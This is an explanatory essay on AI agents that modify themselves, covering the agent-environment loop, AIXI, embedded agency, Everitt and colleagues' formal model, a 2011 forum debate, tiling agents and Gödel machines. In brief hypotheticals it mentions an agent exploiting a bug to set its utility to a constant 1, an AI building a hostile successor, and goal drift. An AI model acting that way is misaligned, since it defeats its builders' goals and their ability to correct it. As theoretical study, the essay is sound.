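# When an agent's ordinary actions can rewrite its own mind

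## How can an ordinary action change the agent that takes it?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a person. Self-modification occurs when an agent's action changes its own future behaviour, goals or program. Any agent that runs on physical hardware can in principle modify itself, because its hardware is part of the world it acts on. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that people could in principle alter the circuitry of their own brains, and that only a lack of technology and knowledge limits them to crude changes. A robot with fingers could modify itself more easily, by using a keyboard to edit the file that serves as its brain.

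The usual theory of rational choice leaves this possibility out of its basic model of an agent.

### The standard loop

The picture has two boxes, agent and environment. At each step the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent takes in, such as a camera image, a line of text, or a number. The history is the alternating sequence of all actions and percepts so far (a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on).

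Three functions describe the agent. Its policy is the rule by which it picks its next action based on its history, meaning everything it has done and observed so far. Its belief gives the probabilities of what it will observe next, given its history and its next action. Its utility function defines what the agent is trying to achieve by scoring histories. In Everitt and colleagues' version, each step earns a score between 0 and 1, and later scores count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a point ten steps away counts as about 0.35 of a point now. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, is the special case where each observation includes a reward and the utility is the latest reward.

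To choose well, the agent calculates a total for each available action. It uses its belief to work out what might follow, scores the possible results with its utility function, and adds the value of acting well from then on. It takes the action with the highest total.

When a policy is defined over whole histories, an agent can learn without changing its policy. Suppose a parcel-sorting robot crushes a few boxes on Monday and handles boxes gently on Tuesday. It follows the same policy on both days, one that returns a firm grip for histories without crushed boxes and a gentle grip for histories with some. Everitt and colleagues treat Q-learning the same way. The algorithm keeps revising its estimates of which action is best in which situation, but it follows one policy throughout because the procedure for revising them never changes. Self-modification differs from learning in this sense because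 it replaces the function that maps histories to actions.

The loop does not allow for such a replacement, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) shows why. It models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and Hutter stipulates that the work tapes are "mutually inaccessible". In every cycle, the agent's machine writes an action, the environment's machine reads it and writes a percept, and the agent's machine reads that percept. An action can therefore come back to the agent only as a percept, which the agent's unchanged program then processes.

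Hutter did consider robots that break. When a robot's battery runs flat, he counts this as zero reward from then on. He points out that the robot may "die" before it learns to recharge, so its builders must give it some survival skills in advance. Zero reward forever is a tolerable way to represent death, but it can't represent a robot that keeps moving under a different program, because in the agent-environment loop the same policy picks every action.

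The purest agent of this type is Hutter's AIXI. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Each program starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with about a thousand times the weight. AIXI discards programs that contradict the history, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the programs that remain, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under those starting weights, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no computer, however fast, could run it exactly. Since the environments it considers are all computable, none of them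 contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' separation of mind from body. Its actions respond to what it observes, but nothing that happens in the environment overwrites its policy.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard theory of reinforcement learning as one of "decoupled" agents, whose policies are separate from the world they act in. The paper argues that this separation fails once other agents are present. Because those agents form predictions about it, an agent that wants to model them accurately must also model itself as part of the world.

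### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes in button presses and outputs pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself. He can treat himself as "an unchanging indivisible atom" because he is not part of the game he is trying to control. AIXI is the mathematical version of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant call both of them dualistic. In a dualistic model, the agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and observations.

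Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no screen and no controller, only an environment with her in it. Demski and Garrabrant call her an embedded agent and list four marks of the condition: she has no well-defined channels for input and output, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she consists of the same sort of parts as everything around her. (Hutter also describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, but he means only that it interacts with one.)

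The four marks are connected. Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts, and anything that can move parts around can move hers. Alexei's controller has a fixed set of buttons, none of which affects Alexei's brain, but nothing guarantees that what Emmy does with her hands will leave her brain unchanged. So Emmy, unlike Alexei, has to work out how to be sure that the changes she makes to herself will help and will preserve her original goals.

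### From a finger to a policy

One example from Everitt and colleagues is a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code. In a version where the robot types the patch, its program sends a voltage to a motor in one finger. The finger presses a key, the key closes a circuit, and the terminal stores a character. A few hundred characters later, the robot presses the keys that save the file. The robot's controller loads its instructions from this file, so after the next load, the robot uses a new rule to turn histories into actions.

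Each of those links is ordinary cause and effect, with the same voltages and movements the robot would use to type a letter. If the terminal's cable had led to another robot, the same keystrokes would have reprogrammed that robot. The typing is a self-modification because the file ends up in the robot that typed it, several steps after the motor command.

*Autopoietic Turing Machine* (Bang, 2025) describes a sculpture in which a pair of 3D-printed hands type continuously on a keyboard with six keys. Four keys move a pointer through the machine's memory, and the other two write a 0 or a 1 at the pointer's position. That memory holds the program that drives the hands. The program has 32 numbered states, and 16 bits specify what the hands do in each. One instruction might be that in state 13, with a 0 under the pointer, the hands type 1, move the pointer up and go to state 26. The "type 1" part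 is stored in a single bit. If the pointer is on that bit when a finger presses the 0 key, the instruction becomes "type 0", and the next time the machine is in state 13 with a 0 under the pointer, it types with a different finger. Bang designed the language so that every possible string of bits is a valid program, so the machine always has a program to run, whatever the hands type.

Software agents can change themselves without any physical action. The coding agent in *SelfSearch* (2026) has a command line and a file editor, and the same implementation uses both to do the tasks people set it and to rewrite its own instructions and tools. Overwriting a file takes the same kind of command whether the file is part of a task or part of the agent.

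The change can also be accidental. Bang reports that keys on the sculpture sometimes stick, which moves the pointer one time too many, or don't go all the way down, which leaves a bit unchanged. The resulting program is one that the machine's own instructions would not have produced. Besides their robot at the terminal, Everitt and colleagues describe a more drastic accident, in which a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer system. From then on, the rover's policy is whatever the damaged computer does, which may be to sit still or to turn left forever.

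Everitt and colleagues count both the crash and the patch as modifications because both change the agent's future policy. Everyday speech would call only the patch a modification and the crash a mishap, but their classification is better for a theory of choice. An agent that plans ahead has to predict its own later actions, and overlooking a rock makes that prediction wrong in the same way as overlooking a patch.

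### What the agent may not know

The rover's problem may be that it is unaware it can change itself. If its designers built it on the standard loop, its model of the world can represent rocks, wheels and lost time, but not a policy that a rock could break. It can predict the jolt, but it will still plan the rest of the route as though its present policy will control it. Everitt and colleagues expect agents with a dualistic view of the world to be typically unaware that they can change themselves, and warn that they may do so by accident.

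Even if the rover knows that a collision can damage its computer, it may not know which collisions will. Likewise, a robot may have learned that one of the forty terminals in a building holds its code, so it knows that it can rewrite itself, but not whether using a particular terminal will do so. The formal model of Everitt and colleagues sets this separate difficulty aside by assuming that the agent knows exactly what each of its actions would do to it. They call relaxing that assumption an important next step. They also expect that more intelligent agents are more likely to find out how to reprogram themselves. The ignorance may therefore be temporary, but it could end gradually, and the agent could make a mistake before it does.

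There may be no fact about which actions change the agent, because there may be no fact about where the agent ends. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, counts a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors as part of its environment, and treats a person's muscles and skeleton the same way. The general rule, given in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a review of robots that improve themselves, counts the body as part of the agent because the agent can change it, for instance by choosing or designing a new gripper. Both rules depend on what the agent can change, but a robot that attaches a new gripper changes its environment under the textbook's rule and itself under the review's.

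Sutton and Barto allow the boundary between agent and environment to go in different places for different purposes. One complicated robot may contain several agents, with the decisions of a high-level agent forming part of the situation that a lower-level one faces. Rewriting the high-level agent's program would then change the lower-level agent's environment. One of their exercises asks what a driver's actions are. They could be pressure on the pedals, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of destination, and the student has to decide whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one level or whether it is "a free choice". Demski and Garrabrant find the same freedom when an agent has an exact copy elsewhere. The agent may take itself to control both bodies or only one, depending on how it draws the boundary around "yourself".

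Even if grippers and muscles are peripheral, Bang's sculpture makes it doubtful that the program is plainly the agent's own. Bang points out that the sculpture can be described in two ways. In the first, the hands move through about 10¹⁵⁴ different machines, one for each possible content of the memory. In the second, there is a single machine with 10¹⁵⁴ states, which moves from state to state and never changes. The fingers, keys and bits are the same in both. A keystroke that flips a bit rewrites the program under the first description, but no keystroke does under the second, where the machine, like the parcel robot that learned to be gentle, keeps one fixed policy while its history grows.

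## Is there a line between changing oneself and building something else?

If a robot can patch itself with the same keystrokes that would reprogram another robot, it is not obvious that patching itself deserves its own name. In 2011, two commenters on an online forum argued about this. One wanted to drop the word "self-modification", while the other thought it described one of the most dangerous things an AI could do.

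The defender argued that an AI can make only two kinds of irrecoverable mistake: destroying the planet in one go, and botching a change to its own code. The sceptic replied that an AI could also build and release a hostile AI quite unlike itself. The original AI would still be well-meaning and would not have modified itself, but the result could be just as bad. The sceptic concluded that self-modification is a special case of engineering, so people who learn how to make an AI do engineering safely will also get safe self-modification.

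The defender answered that "self-modification" should also cover building another AI of roughly equal or greater power, but not building a toaster. A rule against editing its own code would not stop an AI from writing a better version on another machine, and the defender doubted that any theorem would depend on which route the AI took. Under the narrower meaning, it was also unclear whether an AI modifies itself if it copies itself onto another computer and alters the copy, or if it rewrites itself but keeps the old code. The sceptic agreed that these cases were unclear, then asked what separates the wider kind of self-modification from making a toaster. The sceptic expected any theorem about the wider kind to hold for every possible action, in which case the term would add nothing.

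### The copy in China

The defender offered a theorem about causal decision theory, in which an agent ranks its actions by what each would cause. A problem is action-determined if it is just a list of options, where each option leads to various outcomes with various probabilities and each outcome has a utility. The defender claimed that an ideal causal agent that expects only problems like this will never choose to modify itself, though it will choose many other actions. For example, if the options have expected utilities of 3, 5 and 4, the agent already takes the 5. A rewritten agent would choose from the same list, so it could do no better.

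The theorem fails when the payoff depends on what sort of agent is choosing. In the puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a traveller from the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so a causal agent would keep its money. A driver who foresaw this would leave the agent in the desert, so the agent would gain by turning itself, in advance, into one that pays.

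The sceptic looked for a counterexample among the simpler problems. An AI in North America wants to respond to events in China, but signal delays slow its responses, so it would do better with a copy of itself there. The defender counted an identical copy as a self-modification only in an empty sense, if at all. The sceptic then made the copy imperfect by supposing that perhaps the AI can evaluate its goal only with information available in America, so a copy in China has to pursue a best estimate of the goal. The defender thought that an ideal agent could predict results it couldn't see, and that a copy that learned new things in China would revise its probabilities but keep its goal.

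The sceptic then stipulated that the American machine can only press a button. Pressing it destroys the American machine and switches on another that has been in China all along, with a cruder version of the goal. If that version is close enough to the original, a rational agent presses the button.

The defender saw two ways to describe pressing the button. If the machine in China is part of the environment, pressing the button is an ordinary choice with predicted consequences, not self-modification. If the machine is an agent, pressing the button is self-modification, but the outcome now depends on another agent's choices, so the problem is no longer action-determined. The theorem holds under both descriptions, but only because the same action counts as self-modification under one and not the other, which is close to what the sceptic had been arguing.

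By the end, the defender and the sceptic agreed that self-modification has an exact meaning in some mathematical models but not for an AI acting in the real world. In the defender's strictest version, an action-determined problem needs an agent that appears without a cause, can't be predicted, and then chooses from a list. No real problem is like that. The sceptic preferred to discard such models, while the defender compared the idea to a perfectly straight line, which is useful even though none exists in the world. The defender wanted to keep the models because someone who builds an AI to make paperclips doesn't want it to turn itself into one that makes staples, and that concern remains even if "self-modification" has no exact meaning.

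### Four criteria and four cases

The exchange contains three possible definitions of self-modification. Everitt and colleagues use a fourth, which counts anything that changes the agent's future policy. The four definitions classify the cases differently.

| Criterion | Altered copy on another computer | Rewrite that keeps the old code | Toaster | Button that starts the machine in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
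| The change happens in the same physical object | No | Yes | No | No |
| The result has equal or greater power | Yes, if the copy is as capable | Yes, if the new version is as capable | No | Only if the machine in China is as capable |
| The agent's future policy changes | No, the original carries on as before | Yes, once the new code runs | No | Yes, because the old machine stops acting |
| The agent would let the other agent face the problem | Yes, if the copy would do better | Yes, if the new version would do better | Yes, if the problem is to brown some bread | Yes, if the result is better by the old goal |

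Physical identity is an easy criterion to apply, but an AI can easily get around it. It could alter a copy of itself on a second computer and then shut down the first, which has the same effect as rewriting itself except that the hardware is different. A finer version of the criterion measures how well the agent could run some other program on its existing hardware. A person with enough paper can work through any program by hand, but perhaps billions of times more slowly than a machine built for it. An AI that can write and run machine code has no such handicap, and one that has to use a higher-level language might be 10 to 100 times slower. This measures how close an agent can come to becoming something else, but it doesn't establish where self-modification begins.

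The power criterion excludes the toaster, as the defender intended, but it also excludes some of the worst accidents. An AI that decided to overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi would end up with almost no power, so under this criterion it would not count as having modified itself. The defender's own example has a milder form of the same problem. An AI that switched from paperclips to staples and became slightly less competent would fall below the threshold, even though the change of goal is what its builders feared.

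Everitt and colleagues' criterion handles those accidents well, because both change what the agent will do. It gives the right answer once someone has said which later machine is the agent, but the cases put that in doubt. If the agent is the American machine, then its future policy after the button destroys it is to do nothing, like the policy of a wrecked rover. On this reading, pressing the button is a kind of suicide, which leaves out the machine in China, the reason for pressing it. If the agent is whatever carries on the American machine's project, then the agent moves to China and acquires a cruder goal.

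A similar gap appears when two AIs work on each other. Suppose neither can edit its own code, but each uses the other as a tool and keeps improving it. Over time, both get better much as a single self-improving AI would, and an observer who treated the pair as one system would say it had modified itself.

The last criterion is the defender's most precise proposal. It says that an agent self-modifies on a problem if, before the problem begins, it would accept an offer to have at least one different agent face the problem instead. This test doesn't depend on hardware, but it does require a prior idea of what counts as an agent, since otherwise handing a slice of bread to a toaster would count as self-modification.

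It also mixes two reasons for accepting. Suppose the American machine, slowed by distance, would score 40 by its own goal, a perfect copy in China would score 80, and the available machine with the cruder goal would score 70. Pressing the button gains 30 points because the new machine is in a better place, even though its way of choosing is worse. If both machines had the same options and information, the one with the cruder goal could do no better, and the original would have no reason to replace itself. The theorem holds options and information fixed, but a real replacement usually differs in speed, position or hardware as well as in how it decides, so an agent can have good reasons to replace itself that the theorem does not cover.

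### The successor view

Another response is to accept the sceptic's point and study the broader category of agents that build other agents. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, begin with an agent that can pursue its goal by constructing another agent with the same goal. An agent that rewrites its own code is then a special case, in which the successor shares most of the original's program and runs on the same hardware. They call such agents "tiling" when each would approve the construction of another much like itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

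This settles several of the hard cases. An altered copy on another computer, a rewritten program whose predecessor survives on a disk, and the machine in China are all successors. In each case the agent has to ask whether the successor will reliably pursue the goal when it makes its own decisions, possibly in situations the agent never thought of. That question is the same whether or not the old agent continues to exist.

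The toaster still seems different, perhaps because a fault in it spoils only some toast, while a fault in a successor's way of making decisions can affect every later successor, since each one designs the next. If each step in such a chain carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the goal, the chance that the goal survives a million steps is about 37 per cent. If each successor is instead more careful than the last, so that the chance of failure falls tenfold at each step, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and so on, the total stays below 2 per cent however long the chain gets. But that requires every generation, including those nobody has designed yet, to be ten times more reliable at preserving the goal than the one before.

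The successor view draws a line between products that will go on to make or approve further products and products that won't. This line is more useful than the edge of a computer's case, but it isn't sharp. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, has no goals in any ordinary sense but can still pass a fault on to the next version of itself. The view is also less useful when an agent changes gradually, with no moment when a new agent replaces the old one.

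### Learning, promising and running code

Gradual change also makes the line hard to draw. Someone who learns that a train leaves at six instead of seven will set out earlier, and someone who promises to help a friend move house will probably turn up. Both have changed their future behaviour through something they did. If that is enough for self-modification, then reading a timetable counts.

Because a policy is defined over whole histories, following the timetable doesn't change the person's policy, just as learning to be gentle didn't change the parcel robot's. A promise can work the same way if the person's policy was already to keep promises. If their policy is to break promises when convenient, making one changes nothing, and they need some other device. A smoker who cannot stop by resolving to might give the cigarettes to a neighbour. This changes the smoker's options but not their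 policy, so by this definition it is an action on the world, although the smoker may well describe it as an attempt to change.

Computers can store structure and memory in the same way. This makes it hard to keep the everyday meaning of self-modification by counting only changes to an agent's structure and leaving out changes to beliefs and memories, movements of the body and routine upkeep. Programs in Lisp and Prolog, languages that AI researchers have long used, often keep their goals and some of their methods in data structures that the running program can alter. A Prolog program could be written in four versions, where one can change its stored facts, another can also add rules, a third can delete them, and a fourth can rewrite the logic it uses to apply them. The first looks like learning and the last looks like self-modification, but the programmer gets from one to the other by small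 extensions of the same ability.

Keeping part of the program fixed does not help much either. Suppose a design has a lower program that acts on the world and an upper program that has beliefs about the world and a utility function. The upper program searches through mathematical proofs, and whenever it proves that some other lower program would achieve more, it installs that program and continues searching. The upper program never changes, but it can install a lower program that rewrites itself, so keeping the upper program fixed rules out very little. A universal Turing machine is similar. It reads the description of another machine from its tape and imitates that machine, so it can behave like many different machines while its own table of instructions stays the same.

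Fixed parts help protect an AI's original goal when they control how the results of its reasoning are used. An AI can work out what it would do with a different goal without adopting that goal, much as a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next. If a read-only component evaluates every plan by the original goal, the imagined goal doesn't directly control the AI's actions. This protection lasts only as long as every action goes through that component, and an AI that can build another machine has a way around it.

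People are least willing to call a change of goal learning, but sometimes they do. In *The Ethics of Deep Self-Modification*, Peter Suber imagines a machine that sets out to find the secret of joy and ends up deciding, as some Greek sages did, that tranquillity is better. Suber finds this change of desire "easily classified as learning" and worthy of respect. He contrasts it with a machine that hopes to become less narcissistic and ends up wanting to advance its own ends at the expense of others, even by violence. In both examples, a machine pursues a goal and its desires change in a way it did not expect. The examples differ in whether the result is regrettable by the standards the machine began with. That difference is important, but it doesn't separate learning from self-modification as processes.

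Some people conclude that safe self-modification is the same kind of problem as safe learning. An AI that learns can drift away from its goal, or discover that the concepts used to express its goal do not match the world. Those are also the standard worries about an AI that rewrites itself. Machine-learning systems already change as they learn, so an engineer could not make them safe by attending only to the times when they edit their own source code.

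The argument is right that an agent can lose its goals by either route, but it gives weaker support for treating the two with the same precautions. Builders can hardly switch off learning in a useful AI, but they may be able to do without deeper changes, at least for a time. Ordinary learning also usually leaves the learning procedure intact, so the agent may still be able to use later evidence to correct earlier mistakes. An agent that damages the procedure may be unable to notice the damage. Some changes fall in between, but the two extremes differ in how much of the agent's ability to correct itself a bad change can affect.

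### Tetris and the notebook

Cognitive scientists came to the question by studying how people constantly use their surroundings to help them think. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) distinguished pragmatic physical actions, which bring a person physically closer to a goal, from epistemic ones, which change the person's own computational state so that thinking becomes easier, faster or more reliable.

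Kirsh and Maglio's evidence came from Tetris, the video game in which players turn and slide falling shapes to fit them into gaps. They found that players turned shapes many more times than they would need to if they decided where each shape should go before moving it. Turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about a second. Players seem to turn the shape to see whether it fits. They also sometimes slid a shape all the way to the wall and back before dropping it from a height, plausibly to check that it was in the right column.

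These key presses come close to the kind of action sought in the 2011 argument, since Kirsh and Maglio define them by their effect on the person who acts. But the same press of the same button can be epistemic when the player wants to see the shape from another side and pragmatic when the player needs it to land that way up, and it is often both. The distinction is between purposes rather than movements, so to apply it an observer needs a theory of how the player thinks.

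An extra turn need not change the player's policy, either. The player gets a new view but keeps choosing by the same rule. An ideal agent, which calculates without time or effort, would have no use for a turn that only saved it from imagining the result. Because the standard models assume such an agent, they leave out a whole class of actions that people take to change their own minds, for a reason unrelated to rewriting programs.

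In Tetris, the screen helps the mind without obviously being part of it. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that some aids do become part of the mind. They imagine Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

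Clark and Chalmers did not extend this claim to everything a person writes down. Otto's notebook qualifies because it is constantly in his life, he can easily get at the information in it, and he trusts that information automatically. He also accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there, though they were less sure that this condition is necessary. One objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms his belief about where the museum is when he reads it. They reply that Inga could be described the same way, as believing only that the address is in her memory, and that the extra step explains nothing in either case.

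If Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, he acquires a lasting belief by writing "53rd Street" in it. A prankster who changes the entry to 51st Street while Otto sleeps has tampered with his beliefs as well as his property. Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The Bounds of Cognition*, disagree, arguing that something can have a steady causal influence on a mind without being part of it. On their view, the prankster has altered Otto's environment, and Otto's mind will change when he next reads the page.

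The two sides can agree on everything Otto writes and everywhere he will go, yet disagree about whether the notebook is part of him. The conditions that Clark and Chalmers offer come in degrees, since a notebook can be more or less reliable and close to hand. Someone who uses a shared calendar now and then might meet the conditions only some of the time.

### Sorting changes by their target

Otto could also write down an instruction instead of an address. An entry such as "always ask my sister before spending money" would change how he handles many later situations. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) bases a classification on differences like this one. It separates the rules by which a system operates, the mechanisms that can change those rules, and the criterion for deciding which changes to keep. It then distinguishes four regimes according to the deepest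 of these that a change affects.

In the fixed regime, the system acts without changing its own organisation, like a simple machine following a table it cannot alter. In the local regime, it changes a low-level rule. In the structural regime, it changes a rule that controls other rules, or the mechanism by which it revises rules. In the evaluative regime, it changes the criterion it uses for evaluation.

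A classic model of animal learning, the Rescorla–Wagner model, shows the difference between the middle two. Let V be the strength of an animal's association between a bell and food. After each pairing, V changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

where λ is the highest strength the food can support and αβ sets the speed of learning. If λ is 1 and αβ is 0.2, V rises from 0 to 0.2 after one pairing and to 0.36 after two. Koch treats V as a local rule and the equation as the mechanism that updates it, so ordinary conditioning belongs to the local regime. If the animal's own functioning replaced the equation with a different one, the change would be structural. The animal would then learn differently about whistles and lights as well as bells.

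Koch's human example of a structural change is a card-sorting test in which people have to notice that the sorting rule has changed, say from colour to shape, and switch. His clearest recent artificial example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites the code it uses to improve itself, while people set the standard for keeping or discarding new versions. He finds no uncontroversial example of the evaluative regime among current AI systems. People may come closer when they choose an experience knowing that it will change what they value in ways they cannot foresee.

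Koch separates how deep a change goes from whether the system understands what it is doing. A change is "reflexive" if a representation of the thing changed helped bring it about, and "blind" if none did. A system could blindly alter its own criterion, or deliberate carefully about a trivial habit. The rover's collision with a rock and the robot's deliberate patch may both damage something deep in the program, but only the patch involves a representation of what will change.

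The classification also better explains why learning and self-modification seemed hard to tell apart. Learning a fact may change only the system's state, or at most a local rule, while learning a new way to learn is a structural change. A machine that comes to prefer tranquillity to joy may have changed its criterion, which can also be called learning, but it is a different kind of change from reading a timetable. Koch adds that changing the revision mechanism can impair the system's ability to detect or correct later changes, the danger that the comparison with safe learning tends to hide.

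Changing the criterion is also hard to justify. If the old criterion approved the new one, the change was valid only by the old standard. If some other criterion approved it, that criterion needs justifying in turn. Koch answers only that any definite judgement needs a standard that stays fixed while the judgement is being made, though the system may revise that standard later.

According to Koch, an observer still has to choose the system's boundary before deciding whether the system has modified itself or something else has modified it. When engineers train a language model, an optimiser adjusts the model's numerical parameters. If the system under study is the model alone, something outside has changed it. If the system includes the optimiser and the process that starts it, the same adjustment can count as self-modification. Koch warns that widening the boundary changes which system is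 being studied. Doing so does not show that the original model could modify itself.

The answer in the 2011 cases also depends on where the observer draws the boundary. An AI that alters a copy on another computer has performed an ordinary action if the boundary includes only the first computer, but has modified part of itself if it includes both. The observer must also choose a timescale. A reflex can be treated as fixed while someone pulls a hand away from a flame, though the circuits behind it change over weeks of training.

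Koch proposes testing how deep a change goes by giving the system new tasks. A local change should affect what the system has already learned but leave its way of learning much as it was, while a structural change should show up across many tasks. The test can be hard to interpret, because a procedure that adjusts its own learning speed might be changing its mechanism or might be following a more complicated mechanism that never changes. Bang's typing hands could be described in the same two ways. Koch leaves the choice of boundary to the analyst, who has to state it and keep to it, whereas some formal theories try to derive it from the system's own workings.

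## How do formal models mark the actions that change the mind?

Koch's analyst has to draw a boundary around the agent before asking whether the agent has modified itself. In their 2016 model, Everitt and colleagues skip that step by defining every action to include its effect on the agent. Each action pairs a world action, which affects only the environment, with the name of the policy that the agent will use at the next step. Ordinary actions, such as keystrokes, don't show whether they will change the agent that takes them.

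At step t the agent takes the action (wₜ, pₜ₊₁), where wₜ is a world action and pₜ₊₁ is the name of the agent's next policy. The environment responds to wₜ with a percept eₜ. The policy named pₜ₊₁ then determines the next pair from the history. A history therefore runs w₁p₂e₁w₂p₃e₂ and so on, with p₂ before e₁ because the agent picks its next policy before it sees the percept. The full model needs a finite set of world actions, a finite set of percepts, a set of names, and a rule that assigns a policy to each name. If the names are strings of 0s and 1s, the rule can be a program interpreter, and picking a name then means picking source code.

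The agent must choose a policy at every step, even to keep its current one. "No modification" means that the name in the pair is that of the policy already in use, and a policy that always chooses itself is non-modifying. If there is only one name to choose, the model reduces to the standard loop.

### Why policies need names

The action can't contain the next policy itself, though that would be simpler, because there are too many policies. A policy assigns an action to every history, and histories in this model record the policies chosen so far, so if there were N policies, there would be at least N histories. Even with only two actions to choose from, there would then be at least 2ᴺ ways to assign an action to every history, and each way is a policy. That is impossible if there are only N policies, because 2ᴺ is larger than N even when N is infinite.

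Using names avoids the contradiction but leaves some policies unnamed. When names are strings of bits, such a policy is easy to describe. If we list all the names and all the histories, we can define a policy that responds to the first history differently from the first named policy, to the second history differently from the second named policy, and so on. This policy differs from every named policy on at least one history, so no string names it.

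If the best policy had no name, no action could select it. Everitt and colleagues show that one can always add a name for it. They take the best policy for choosing world actions alone, then give a new name to the policy that takes those same world actions and always picks the new name. Adding a name enlarges the set of actions, so they also show that this policy is still the best one in the enlarged set.

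### Changing the goal instead

In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function, and its next policy is whichever one is best by that function. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command into the same interface that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. The model pairs the move "Knight F3" with the agent's current utility function and the command with the constant function 1.

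At least in the standard loop, choosing a utility function is no more restrictive than choosing a policy, because every policy is best for some goal. For any policy, one can write a utility function that assigns 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would take and 0 otherwise. A change of goal can therefore produce any change in behaviour.

Neither version lets an action rewrite the agent's belief. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) gives a reason for leaving this out, which is that an agent can't use its current belief to foresee that a different belief would predict better. It has to learn that from past observations, and the standard model already does this when it updates on the history.

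### Who will be acting tomorrow?

To compare pairs, an agent has to forecast what will follow each of them. Everitt and colleagues define two probability measures over histories, which take the probabilities of percepts from the same belief but predict the agent's own actions differently:

Realistic: P(aₜ | history) = πₜ(aₜ | history)

Ignorant: P(aₜ | history) = π₁(aₜ | history)

Here aₜ is the whole pair, π₁ is the policy the agent started with, and πₜ is the policy it picked one step before t. Each expression equals 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for every other action.

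Suppose a delivery robot earns nothing at step one and one point at each later step if it delivers a parcel, with a discount factor of 0.9. At step one it picks the name of a policy that sits still forever. Under the ignorant measure, the original policy keeps delivering parcels from then on, which is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. Under the realistic measure, the robot sits still and earns 0. The ignorant measure therefore overestimates the value of this choice by 9 points, even if the robot's beliefs about the streets and customers are all correct.

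Agents built on the standard loop typically plan by the ignorant measure. Even an agent that knows all about self-modification could plan this way if its designers designed it to score the future as though its present policy would continue.

### What a modification may not affect

Both measures rely on an assumption called modification-independence. A function is modification-independent if it gives the same result for any two histories that become identical when the names are deleted, leaving only w₁e₁w₂e₂ and so on. Everitt and colleagues assume this of the agent's belief and of every utility function. If a robot would lift the same boxes and see the same things with or without a rewrite, each utility function gives both futures the same score, and the robot expects the same percepts after the same next movement. Policies are exempt, so a policy's actions may depend on the names in the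 history.

Under this assumption, the agent's utility function has no built-in penalty for rewriting the agent. A designer could add one, but it would also deter useful changes, such as a switch to a faster program that behaves in almost the same way. It may be hard to write a utility function that allows only those useful changes.

For beliefs, Everitt and colleagues call the assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But it is more restrictive than that suggests. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver rescues only a traveller who will pay later. Two travellers can make the same movements at the roadside, but only the one who has silently adopted a policy of paying sees the car door open. The assumption rules this driver out because the percept depends on the policy.

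Modification-independence also means that a succession of policies can achieve nothing that a single policy could not. For any self-modifying policy, Everitt and colleagues construct a "world policy" that picks only world actions, choosing at each point the one that the policy then in force would have chosen. The two policies lead to the same movements and percepts with the same probabilities, so they have the same value. Like Bang's typing hands, the agent can be described as many machines or as one, and in the 2016 model the choice of description doesn't affect how much utility it can get.

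### From the Gödel machine to the pair

A real machine might rewrite itself to save computing time, but the agents in the 2016 model would save none, because their calculations take no time. Speed matters a great deal in the Gödel machine, an earlier design that Everitt and colleagues use as an example. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes it as a program with one part that deals with the environment, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program itself, what is known of the environment, the resources each computation uses and the utility function. The machine generates possible rewrites together with proofs about them. It runs a rewrite only after proving that switching to it would give higher utility than carrying on as before.

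A machine that doesn't rewrite itself now keeps searching for something better, so the proof has to show that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for a later one. The rewrite can still be small. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8:00 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. A machine whose policy includes no evening shopping trip should be able to prove that it should add one now and work out the route later. A rewrite can also replace the proof searcher, or even the utility function if the new one is better by the standard of the old one.

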